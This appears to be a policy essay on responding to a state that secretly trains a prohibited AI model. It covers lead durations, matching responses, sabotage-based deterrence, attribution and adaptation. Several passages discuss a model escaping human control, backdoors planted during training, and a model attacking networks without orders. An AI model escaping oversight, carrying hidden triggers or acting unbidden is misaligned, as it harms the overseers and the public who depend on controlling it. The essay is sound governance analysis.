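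Secrecy would make such a failure more likely and harder to contain. Fewer people would be looking for warning signs, and if the model escaped onto foreign computers, the owner could get help only by admitting what it had built. The threat of nuclear retaliation would be of little use here, because threatening the owner's cities doesn't restrain a system the owner can't control.

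## How quickly the advantage fades

A secret lead is worth having only while other countries lack a model as good. The length of that period depends on whether it is measured by how long the model remains the best, how long others take to reach its level, or how long the gains made with it last.

What a government gains from a prohibited model can last much longer than the model's lead over others. If it uses the model to steal the plans for a fighter jet, they could be useful for 20 years, even if better models appear within months, though a stolen password may be useless a week later, when the victim changes it. Commercial gains tend to fade faster. Epoch AI argues that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a model that doesn't improve, because open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models. This matters less for a violator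 that keeps its model secret, since it wouldn't be selling the model.

### How long leads last in open competition

For about a year, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. No model since has led for that long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

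A model that loses first place may still be nearly as good as the new leader. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored the top three models at 166, 164 and 162. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

The time others take to match a model is a better guide to how long its abilities remain exclusive. Epoch AI measured how far open models trail closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The two dates were on average four months apart, compared with three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

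Four months is a generous estimate for the open models. To account for uncertainty in the test scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher central score, the gap grew to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on average, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. They also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.

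*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models only on hacking. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

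The open models were further behind on longer tasks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and none of the simulated networks had anyone defending it.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models across five fields, including hacking, mathematics and software engineering. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. The centre chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, which DeepSeek had less chance to prepare for.

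| Measurement | Who trails whom | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, hacking | Two Chinese open models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | 6 to 7 months |
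| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | About 8 months |

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

These averages may also be a poor guide to a model that leaps ahead, because nobody can measure how long others take to catch up until they have caught up. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

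### How others catch up

The most obvious way to catch up is to use more chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Barnett estimates that better algorithms add a further threefold to sixtyfold gain a year.

Suppose a violator trains its model with ten times as much computing power as a rival can use. If the rival's effective computing power grows by a factor of *a* each year, the rival can train an equally good model after ln 10 / ln *a* years.

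| What improves for the rival | Factor per year | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Algorithms only, lowest estimate | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Both, with the lowest estimate | 7.5 | 14 months |
| Both, with the highest estimate | 150 | 5.5 months |

Real models have closed gaps of this size quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

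If algorithms alone explained this, they would have had to improve about 170-fold a year, well above the highest estimate. The figure for GPT-5 may be too high, or OpenAI may have used its computing power inefficiently. Moonshot may also have learned from its competitors' models.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic claims that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total was 16 billion tokens, more than the 10 billion in the earlier distillation example. Just Security adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much this improved the companies' models.

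The fastest way to catch up is to steal the weights, since a thief with enough chips could run the model almost immediately. A thief who steals only the methods catches up more slowly, because they still have to train a model. Splice Today reports that a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted in January of stealing more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI infrastructure, including the design of its chips.

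### When everyone else stands still

All the measured gaps come from a period when companies were racing to buy chips, improve algorithms and copy one another. Under a working ban, complying countries have agreed to stop most of this. They also can't distil a secret model, because they can't send it questions. A violator's lead could therefore last for years, or grow.

Suppose a violator trains a model with 10^26 operations while everyone else observes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The model doesn't get worse with age, though the chips may wear out. If research stops everywhere, the model therefore keeps at least a hundredfold advantage in training compute over any new lawful one for as long as the ban lasts.

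If algorithms improve, the violator may benefit more than anyone else. If they became three times as efficient each year and the limit stayed the same, a lawful training run could match the violator's original model after about four years. But Barnett points out that governments would have to lower the limit once better methods made it possible to train dangerous models below it. If they cut it to a third each year, lawful models would not improve. The violator could ignore the limit and use the better methods to train a new model on its old chips. After four years, its lead in effective computing would have grown from a hundredfold to nearly ten-thousandfold.

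MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms. If nobody else is improving them, a covert project has to find new methods itself, with far fewer researchers and chips. Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary in any halt lasting more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, though they could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

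The restrictions may slow the violator, but they may also make it harder for the countries that comply to catch up. If the violator finds better methods, those countries won't have them. Many of their experts will have moved to other work, and the rest will be out of practice at large training runs.

Plan A accepts more leakage because it makes research public. Partly for this reason, it favours progress that comes from adding chips, which a covert project can't download. Where algorithms do improve, it suggests that regulation favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning or software designed together with a particular chip.

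This helps the lawful projects much more than the violator. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even if one violator had all the rest, the lawful projects would have 66 times as many. If their stock then grew 2.5-fold a year while the violator's stayed the same, they would have about 410 times as many after two years. If both sides had the same published methods, the violator would soon fall behind.

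Under Plan A, then, a violator's lead should fade at least as fast as in a race. The drawback is that lawful models also become more capable and could become dangerous themselves.

### Training a model to match

If the countries that complied choose a matching response and train a comparable model of their own, it takes

decision time + chip reallocation time + training time + testing time.

Suppose governments need a month to decide, a month to move chips from other work, three months to train their own model and a month to test it. The table counts from the day the violator finishes training and covers two cases, one in which the governments discover the violator's model that day and one in which the violator first uses it unnoticed for six months.

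| Stage | Length | Finished, if discovered at once | Finished, after six months of undetected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 month | Month 1 | Month 7 |
| Chip reallocation | 1 month | Month 2 | Month 8 |
| Training | 3 months | Month 5 | Month 11 |
| Testing | 1 month | Month 6 | Month 12 |

The violator therefore has the only such model for six months or a year. The six-month figure falls within the range of gaps measured in open competition, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If governments took four months to decide, as they did over the chip embargo in the earlier example, the violator would have the only such model for nine or fifteen months.

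The violator could also keep improving its model. With 10,000 hidden chips, it could complete the long reinforcement learning run described earlier in 23 days. By the time the others have matched the model they discovered, the violator may have a better one. They could try to train a more capable model instead, but doubling the computing on the same chips would add another three months.

Training is the easiest stage to shorten, since the compliant countries have most of the world's chips. Matching the half-trillion-weight model in 90 days takes about 29,000 H100s. With 290,000, it would take nine days, although reinforcement learning and repairing failed runs wouldn't speed up as much. Electricity probably wouldn't be the obstacle, since 290,000 H100s would need less than half a gigawatt, and Epoch AI thinks the United States could supply a centralised project of 7.4 gigawatts without much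 difficulty.

Moving the chips could be hard, because the safeguards that prevent secret training also hinder a matching response. If inspectors have split a data centre's chips into small groups with slow connections between them, technicians will have to rewire it. Chips designed only for inference may be of little use. If the violator holds half of the codes that keep the others' chips running, it can withhold them.

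If the ban exists because such models may be uncontrollable, testing is the most dangerous stage to cut to save a month. Yet it also looks like the easiest stage to skip, especially if officials think that every week gives the enemy an advantage.

Intelligence services might try to steal the violator's model instead. In the example, this would save the four months of chip reallocation and training, minus the time the theft takes. The compliant countries would also learn exactly what the violator's model can do. But its owner might have trained it to behave badly in certain situations, and a month of testing might not reveal that.

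### What matching restores and what it costs

A matching response would stop the violator from being the only country with such a model. Other governments could analyse intelligence as quickly as the violator, look for the same weaknesses in their own networks and negotiate from a stronger position. But they couldn't recover stolen secrets or undo research the violator had already finished.

The prospect of others matching a prohibited model may be more useful than the match itself, because it can deter the violation. Suppose a lead is worth $1 billion a month to the violator, and getting caught would cost it $50 billion. If the lead would last five years, cheating is worth $60 billion, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. If others would match the model in six months, cheating is worth only $6 billion, and any chance of detection above 12% would be enough to deter it.

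Training a model to match the violator's may end the ban. Once one country is free to exceed the limits, others will ask for the same freedom, and a government that already wanted to leave the agreement could use a doubtful accusation as an excuse. The parties could try to contain this by authorising one joint model, no larger than the violator's, and keeping the limits for everything else. But they would have to agree on who controls that model while they were already accusing one another of cheating.

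The second model may also be as dangerous as the first. If each model has a 10% chance of escaping human control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the two escapes is 19%. If five countries match the violator, there are six models and the chance rises to 47%. Models trained by similar methods might share the same faults, which would make the combined chance lower, though not below 10%.

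Whether the countries should train a matching model therefore depends on why they wanted the ban. A second model removes much of the danger if they mainly feared that a rival would dominate them, but adds to it if they feared losing control of AI. In that case, they would do better to concentrate on the violator's chips and its next training run. Many governments would fear both and might disagree about which was worse.

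### A supervised reserve project

Countries could speed up a matching response by preparing for it while the ban still holds. A reserve project would keep staff, chips and software ready under international supervision. How much time it saves depends on how much work it is allowed to do in advance.

| Reserve | Decision | Chips | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
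| Staff, software and 29,000 chips ready | 1 month | None | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| The same with 290,000 chips | 1 month | None | 9 days | 1 month | About 2.3 months |
| A finished model in storage | 1 month | None | None | None | 1 month |

Training up to the legal limit in advance would save little time. The MIRI limit of 10^24 operations is about 1% of what the example model needs, so the head start would save about one day of the 90-day training run.

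Having the chips ready saves much more time, but keeping 290,000 of them in one place also makes cheating easier. The host country could expel the inspectors and train its own prohibited model in nine days. Splitting the chips between two countries would reduce this risk, though each could still train the model in 18 days.

Keeping a finished model in storage would allow the fastest response, but training it would mean breaking the limits before anyone had cheated. The countries holding it would have to protect it from theft, and every other country would have to trust them not to use it. If one of the countries holding it was the violator, it might already have a copy.

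Some people have also suggested using a supervised project to estimate how far a covert one could get, which nobody would otherwise know during a long ban. International authorities would run the project with as many chips as they think a violator might have hidden. Inspectors would learn what to look for, and governments could better decide how large a matching model they would need.

But the authorities might build a dangerous model to keep up with a violator that doesn't exist. If they knew how to supervise such a project safely, the case for banning everyone else from doing the same would also be weaker. They could reduce the danger by testing new methods only on small models and estimating what larger ones could do. These estimates would be less reliable and could miss a sudden jump in ability at a larger size, which is what the authorities would most want to know about.

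## Deterring use of the model

Other countries can also leave the model in place and threaten to punish its owner for using it in certain ways. Deterrence means persuading somebody that an act would leave them worse off. Once training has finished, it is too late to deter a state from building the model, but governments can still try to deter particular acts, such as wrecking a power grid, releasing an engineered disease or training a successor. A state that broke the agreement may still be unwilling to do any of these.

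### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial makes an act less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but makes the attacker pay for it afterwards, perhaps in some unrelated way. If a hospital can restore its computers within an hour, an attacker gains little by wiping them, which is denial. If the attacker's country would lose access to foreign banks, that is punishment. Deterrence should work when

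chance of punishment × cost of punishment > chance of success × gain from the act.

Punishment increases the left side, and denial reduces the right side.

Some classic theorists considered denial more persuasive than punishment, according to the RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018). An attacker can see the other side's defences but has to guess whether that side would carry out a threatened punishment. Punishing an attack also risks a wider war.

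Deterrence by denial becomes harder once the model exists. An embargo limits how many copies the owner can run, but 16 chips are enough to run a few hundred. Defences that reduce an attacker's gains take time to build. Governments therefore have to rely more on punishment than they did before training ended.

### What a late penalty can achieve

Penalizing a state after it has trained a prohibited model may still restrain it from using the model, even though the penalty doesn't undo the training. The prospect of such a penalty may also discourage other states from training their own.

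To deter the owner from using the model, other countries have to reserve part of the penalty. Suppose they could impose sanctions that would cost the owner $100 billion. If they impose all of them as soon as they discover the model, the owner would face no further sanctions for attacking somebody with it. If they impose $40 billion at once and reserve $60 billion for an attack, the owner still has a reason not to attack. They could also offer to lift some of the sanctions if the owner gives up its hidden chips.

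For deterrence to work, the owner has to believe that restraint will be rewarded. *What Deters and Why* concludes that deterrence fails as often because the other side is paranoid or desperate as because it sees an opportunity. An owner that expects its rivals to ruin it even if it doesn't use the model may decide to use it while it can.

A penalty will deter the next violator only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds the expected gain. The same condition applies to hiding a copy after a recall. Suppose a second state expects to gain $20 billion from a prohibited model and would face a $50 billion penalty. It estimates a 20% chance that others detect the project during training and a 40% chance that they discover it only afterwards. If governments punish only the projects they catch during training, the expected penalty is $10 billion. Punishing late discoveries as well raises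 it to $30 billion, which is enough to outweigh the gain.

The second state will judge these threats largely by what happened to the first violator. If it thinks governments are only 50% likely to impose the penalty, the expected cost falls to $15 billion and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Governments have reasons to be lenient, since sanctions hurt their own companies and each government would prefer the others to bear the cost. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on the penalties before anyone cheats.

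The penalty should also be higher for finishing a model than for starting one. If the penalties are the same, a state that gets caught halfway through training has no reason to stop.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that races to build superintelligence has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The rivals have a reason to do so whether or not the state can control its system, because the state might use a controlled system to dominate them, and an uncontrolled system would endanger everybody.

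The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees might then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

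Many of these steps have no target once the weights exist. Corrupting the training data does not affect a model that has already been trained, and destroying the data centre with a missile leaves copies elsewhere intact. Attacks on chips can still limit large-scale use and delay a successor. Stealing the weights, a covert step, could help with a matching response. The last step, threatening other things the owner values, works as well as before, but it deters by punishment, while the earlier steps work mostly by denial.

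Delaney suggests that a rival might plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The flaw would persist after training in every copy, and the owner might not dare to use the model for military work. A false claim would take no effort, but it would be hard to believe if the rival had only just found out about the project.

Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He starts from the 70% chance, mentioned earlier, that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

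0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The 25% is therefore his estimate of the chance that threats and sabotage slow the development of superintelligence by at least six months. We can't infer from it how likely a threat is to restrain the owner of a finished model.

MAIM also becomes more dangerous as the milder steps stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on missiles and be dangerously unstable. A finished model running on small hidden clusters would be worse in one respect, because the rival might not know where to strike.

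### Seven conditions and a dispute

David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, examined the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He drew on earlier research to list seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring side can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
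5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the possible net gain.
7. The other side is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with most of these. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, and that rivals might not notice in time. An earlier line would be hard to define, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. He also finds the plan circular, because threats of sabotage are supposed to make rivals open their projects to inspection, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

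Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. If sabotage only delays a state that hopes to dominate the world, deterring that state would take threats of wider punishment, with a greater risk of war. He would prefer red lines around chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor.

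Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years to respond to automated AI research. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Even if sabotage failed to stop a project, they argue, its owner would have to divert money from research to protection.

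MAIM's defenders also respond to critics who say it lacks the reliable retaliation on which nuclear deterrence depends. They point out that MAIM is pre-emptive, so a state sabotages a threatening project without waiting for an attack. The risk of sabotage is a deterrent even if the victim can't prove who did it.

I would expect this defence to work better before training than after it.

Deterring use of the model means threatening to retaliate after an attack. The victim would have to work out who was responsible and decide whether to respond. These problems, which Hendrycks and Khoja could set aside, return once the model is finished. But some red lines become easier to draw, because a blackout is a much clearer event than a gradual advance in AI research.

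### Which uses a threat can reach

The seven conditions give very different results for different uses of a finished model.

| Condition | Destructive cyberattack | Secret intelligence analysis or AI research |
|---|---|---|
| The act crosses the line | Yes, if the line is serious damage | Yes, if the line covers the activity itself |
| Others can monitor the line | The damage is visible, though its source may not be | Rarely |
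| The line is clear | For deaths and long blackouts, but less so for minor damage | Hardly, since lawful models do similar work |
| Others are able to punish | Yes, against most states | Yes, if they find out |
| Others are willing to punish | Probably, after serious harm | Doubtful for spying, more likely for AI research |
| The cost exceeds the gain | Often | Often not, because the chance of getting caught is small |
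| The owner responds to costs | Usually, if it is a state | Usually, if it is a state |

Even for cyberattacks, a red line set at serious damage leaves a lot of hostile activity below the threshold. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye notes that it can be hard to tell whether hidden code in a network is there for spying or for sabotage. A model could break into a hundred power companies and leave such code in all of them without crossing the line until the code caused a blackout.

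The owner could also keep each attack small. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 users in Ukraine for three to six hours. Nye counts this among the attacks that deterrence failed to prevent but that had only modest effects on national security. A model might let a state carry out hundreds of such attacks, none large enough to justify a severe response. Governments could partly address this by basing the penalty on the total damage over a year.

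Secret AI research may be the most dangerous use of the model, but it is harder to deter. Other countries can't punish research they don't know about, and a successor model may be their first clear evidence of it. They would do better to threaten to punish steps they might detect, such as buying more chips or starting a new large training run.

### Tracing an attack

Investigators who study a cyberattack may find the servers it came from, the code it used and mistakes that point to a particular group. Identifying the model that wrote the code is harder, because a program doesn't normally record its author and two models trained on similar data might write nearly the same program. An unusual number of simultaneous attacks would suggest that some capable model was involved, but not which one. Stronger evidence would probably have to come from an informant, intercepted messages or a captured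 server containing the model's working notes.

Whether an attacker used a prohibited model may not matter much for punishing the attack. A state whose hackers destroy a power station is responsible for the damage whether they used a prohibited model, a lawful one or none. Governments can therefore define the forbidden acts by their effects, without having to prove anything about the model.

Identifying the model behind an attack matters more when other states want to punish its owner for having it, or when several parties may have copies. But even if investigators somehow proved that a particular prohibited model had carried out an attack, they still wouldn't know whether its owner or a thief had run it. A third party might even use a stolen copy to provoke a war between the owner and the victim. Identifying the model without identifying the user could therefore make a mistaken response more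 likely.

Nye argues that attribution is a matter of degree, and that imperfect attribution can still deter. An attacker can't be sure how much the victim's intelligence services know. If a state would gain $10 billion from an attack and the penalty is $60 billion, a one-in-five chance of being identified should be enough to deter it.

Convincing the public is harder. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first would not fully explain how it knew who was responsible, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak exposed a valuable source. Early suspicions can also be wrong, as when many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase before the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang.

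### Poison gas in the Second World War and Syria

Chemical weapons are a test of whether threats can prevent the use of something that already exists. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but allowed countries to make and keep it. Several of the main powers in the Second World War had large stocks, yet Germany and Britain never used theirs against each other on the battlefield.

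Threats were part of the reason. Roosevelt said the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first. In a radio address on 10 May 1942, Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* recounts. Nye concludes that the threat of retaliation deterred Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States. Japan did use them against China, which couldn't retaliate in kind.

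Germany had other reasons not to use gas. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) points out that many of Germany's latest chemical agents weren't ready for delivery when the war began. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials made gas a lower priority. The paper still argues that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces. The case therefore supports deterrence, but threats don't fully explain Germany's restraint.

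Syria is a less encouraging example. In August 2012, the United States warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons. A year later, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened military strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The last of the declared stock left Syria in June 2014.

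By then, government helicopters had begun to drop chlorine. International investigators later held the government responsible for several of these attacks, and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In response to the sarin attack, the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, the government used chlorine in Douma, and American, British and French forces carried out a larger strike. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after that, but the government had also recaptured most of the area around Damascus, so it had less reason to use chemical weapons.

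The threat of strikes in 2013 got most of a dangerous stockpile removed, even though the government already had the weapons and had used them. It failed to prevent further use, probably for several reasons. The government was fighting for its survival, its opponents couldn't retaliate in the same way, and the outside powers that could punish it didn't want a war. Russia also protected it at the UN Security Council. Chlorine made it less clear what was prohibited, because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that countries can legally own.

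A finished model resembles the Syrian case more closely in some ways. Lawful models can do some of the same work as a prohibited one, much as chlorine could replace some of the missing sarin. A powerful ally might protect the owner, or the owner might itself have a veto. But removing most of a stock of sarin makes it far less dangerous, while removing most copies of a model achieves much less because one remaining copy of the weights is enough to make more.

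Gas attacks are also easier to detect than attacks that use an AI model, because gas kills people in a particular place and investigators can collect samples. Investigators found that the sarin used in Khan Shaykhun had most likely been made with ingredients from Syria's original stockpile, which inspectors had been able to examine. If a model is secret, people outside the project may have nothing to compare an attack with.

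A threat against every use of the model is also less likely to work than a threat against destructive uses alone, because the owner has to give up more to comply. An army loses little by keeping gas in storage until there is a battle in which gas would help, whereas a model can be useful every day.

### Holders who have little to lose

Threats work least well against non-state groups. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat terrorists separately from rival states and focus on denying terrorists access to chips and model weights. The major powers' restraint in using chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

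A major state usually has trade, territory and a government to protect. In *Can China be Deterred in Cyber Space?* (2016), Nye argues that deterring a state like China from using force may be easier than deterring non-state actors from lesser attacks, partly because major states depend more on other countries. An extremist group may welcome a violent response. Other countries can instead threaten the group's bankers and chip suppliers, who want to stay in business, or a government that shelters it. But somebody who downloads published weights may not need a banker, a chip supplier or a government's shelter.

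Criminals are easier to deter than extremists because they want to keep their money. Police can make extortion less profitable by tracing payments and arresting the people who collect them. This wouldn't help much against a gang that believed, even wrongly, that a model could hide its members' identities perfectly.

### Leaders who expect to win completely

A penalty can't deter a leader who expects that nobody will be able to impose it. Suppose a government believes its model has found a way to disable every rival's weapons. The threat of $500 billion in sanctions would do little to deter it if it expects to control the countries that would impose them. This is true even if the rivals know the plan would fail, because deterrence depends on what the government believes.

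*What Deters and Why* describes many cases, including Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, in which leaders ignored strong evidence that an attack would end badly. Leaders may also attack because they expect their position to get worse. The owner of a prohibited model could easily have the same motive if it expected others to match the model within months.

A secret model could also weaken the forces that are supposed to deter its owner. If it found a way to track submarines, their designers might not be able to fix the weakness in time. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that its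 defences had failed. The state would then make threats that the model's owner knew it could no longer carry out.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, can make states act quickly in a crisis. A rival that suspects the owner of planning one might attack before its own weapons stop working. To reduce this danger, the rival could spread its forces out, keep their control systems off outside networks and tell the owner it has done so. It could also assure the owner that it doesn't plan to attack as long as the owner shows restraint, although both sides would find such assurances hard to believe.

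### A model that acts without orders

Deterrence depends on someone deciding whether to attack. If the model attacks a foreign network without instructions, its owner may not have wanted the attack or even known about it. Sanctions and nuclear retaliation would threaten the owner without restraining the model.

The threat could still make the owner more careful. If governments hold the owner responsible for anything its model does, the owner has a reason to limit the model's internet access, watch it closely and test it before giving it difficult tasks. But the owner can't prevent failures it doesn't foresee, and a penalty large enough to deter a deliberate attack may be a terrible response to an accident.

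The victim may be unable to tell whether the owner ordered the attack or it was an accident. The owner would have good reason to call it an accident even if it had ordered the attack, and might have no way to prove the claim if it were true. The victim could ask for the model's logs and for help in stopping the model. Refusal would be suspicious, but even an innocent owner might refuse, because the logs could reveal its other secret work.

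Harsh penalties may also discourage owners from warning others when a model escapes, since they would have to admit to having built a prohibited model. Governments could promise a much smaller penalty to an owner that reports an escape immediately and helps to contain it. This would make cheating slightly less risky, but the warning could be worth far more than the lost deterrence.

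## Preparing society for a model that cannot be recalled

Threats do little to stop an extremist group, an anonymous thief or a model that acts without orders. Even without finding any copies of the weights, countries can limit the damage such attackers could do by fixing the weaknesses they would exploit and preparing to recover from attacks.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for measures that reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. Bernardi and colleagues think societies will need more adaptation because controlling models gets harder as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

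### The adaptation window

AI policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* also starts from falling costs. A new capability may need a world-class cluster when it first appears, but often runs on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments would have to watch more people every year to permanently keep the wrong people from getting an ability such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

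She suggests using the delay to prepare instead. The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Limits on chips, releases and copies can lengthen it. But if a government delays a dangerous capability by a year and nobody prepares, the same attacks happen a year later.

In hacking, open models have narrowed the gap with the best closed models to four to seven months. AISI warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

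Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding an attack, withstanding it and recovering from it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to an arms company's staff to steal a weapon design. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private, and withstand others by training staff to recognise such emails and letting only a few people open the design files. If the thief gets in anyway, false documents stored among the real ones make the stolen design less useful.

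| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the attack | Arrests, threats of retaliation, early detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders |
| Withstanding it | Repaired software, separate networks | Disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccines |
| Recovering | Backup power, spare parts, practised restarts | Treatment, spare hospital capacity |

### Finding and fixing software flaws

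Much of cyber defence is repairing flaws, mistakes in a program that let an attacker do something its programmers didn't intend. Defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested in practice how much a head start helps defenders. About 50 organisations received the model first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

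Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right, defenders could have started looking for flaws earlier with ordinary models, but so could attackers. Claude may also exaggerate how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

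Fixing has gone much more slowly, at least where outsiders can measure it. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard and cover all Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
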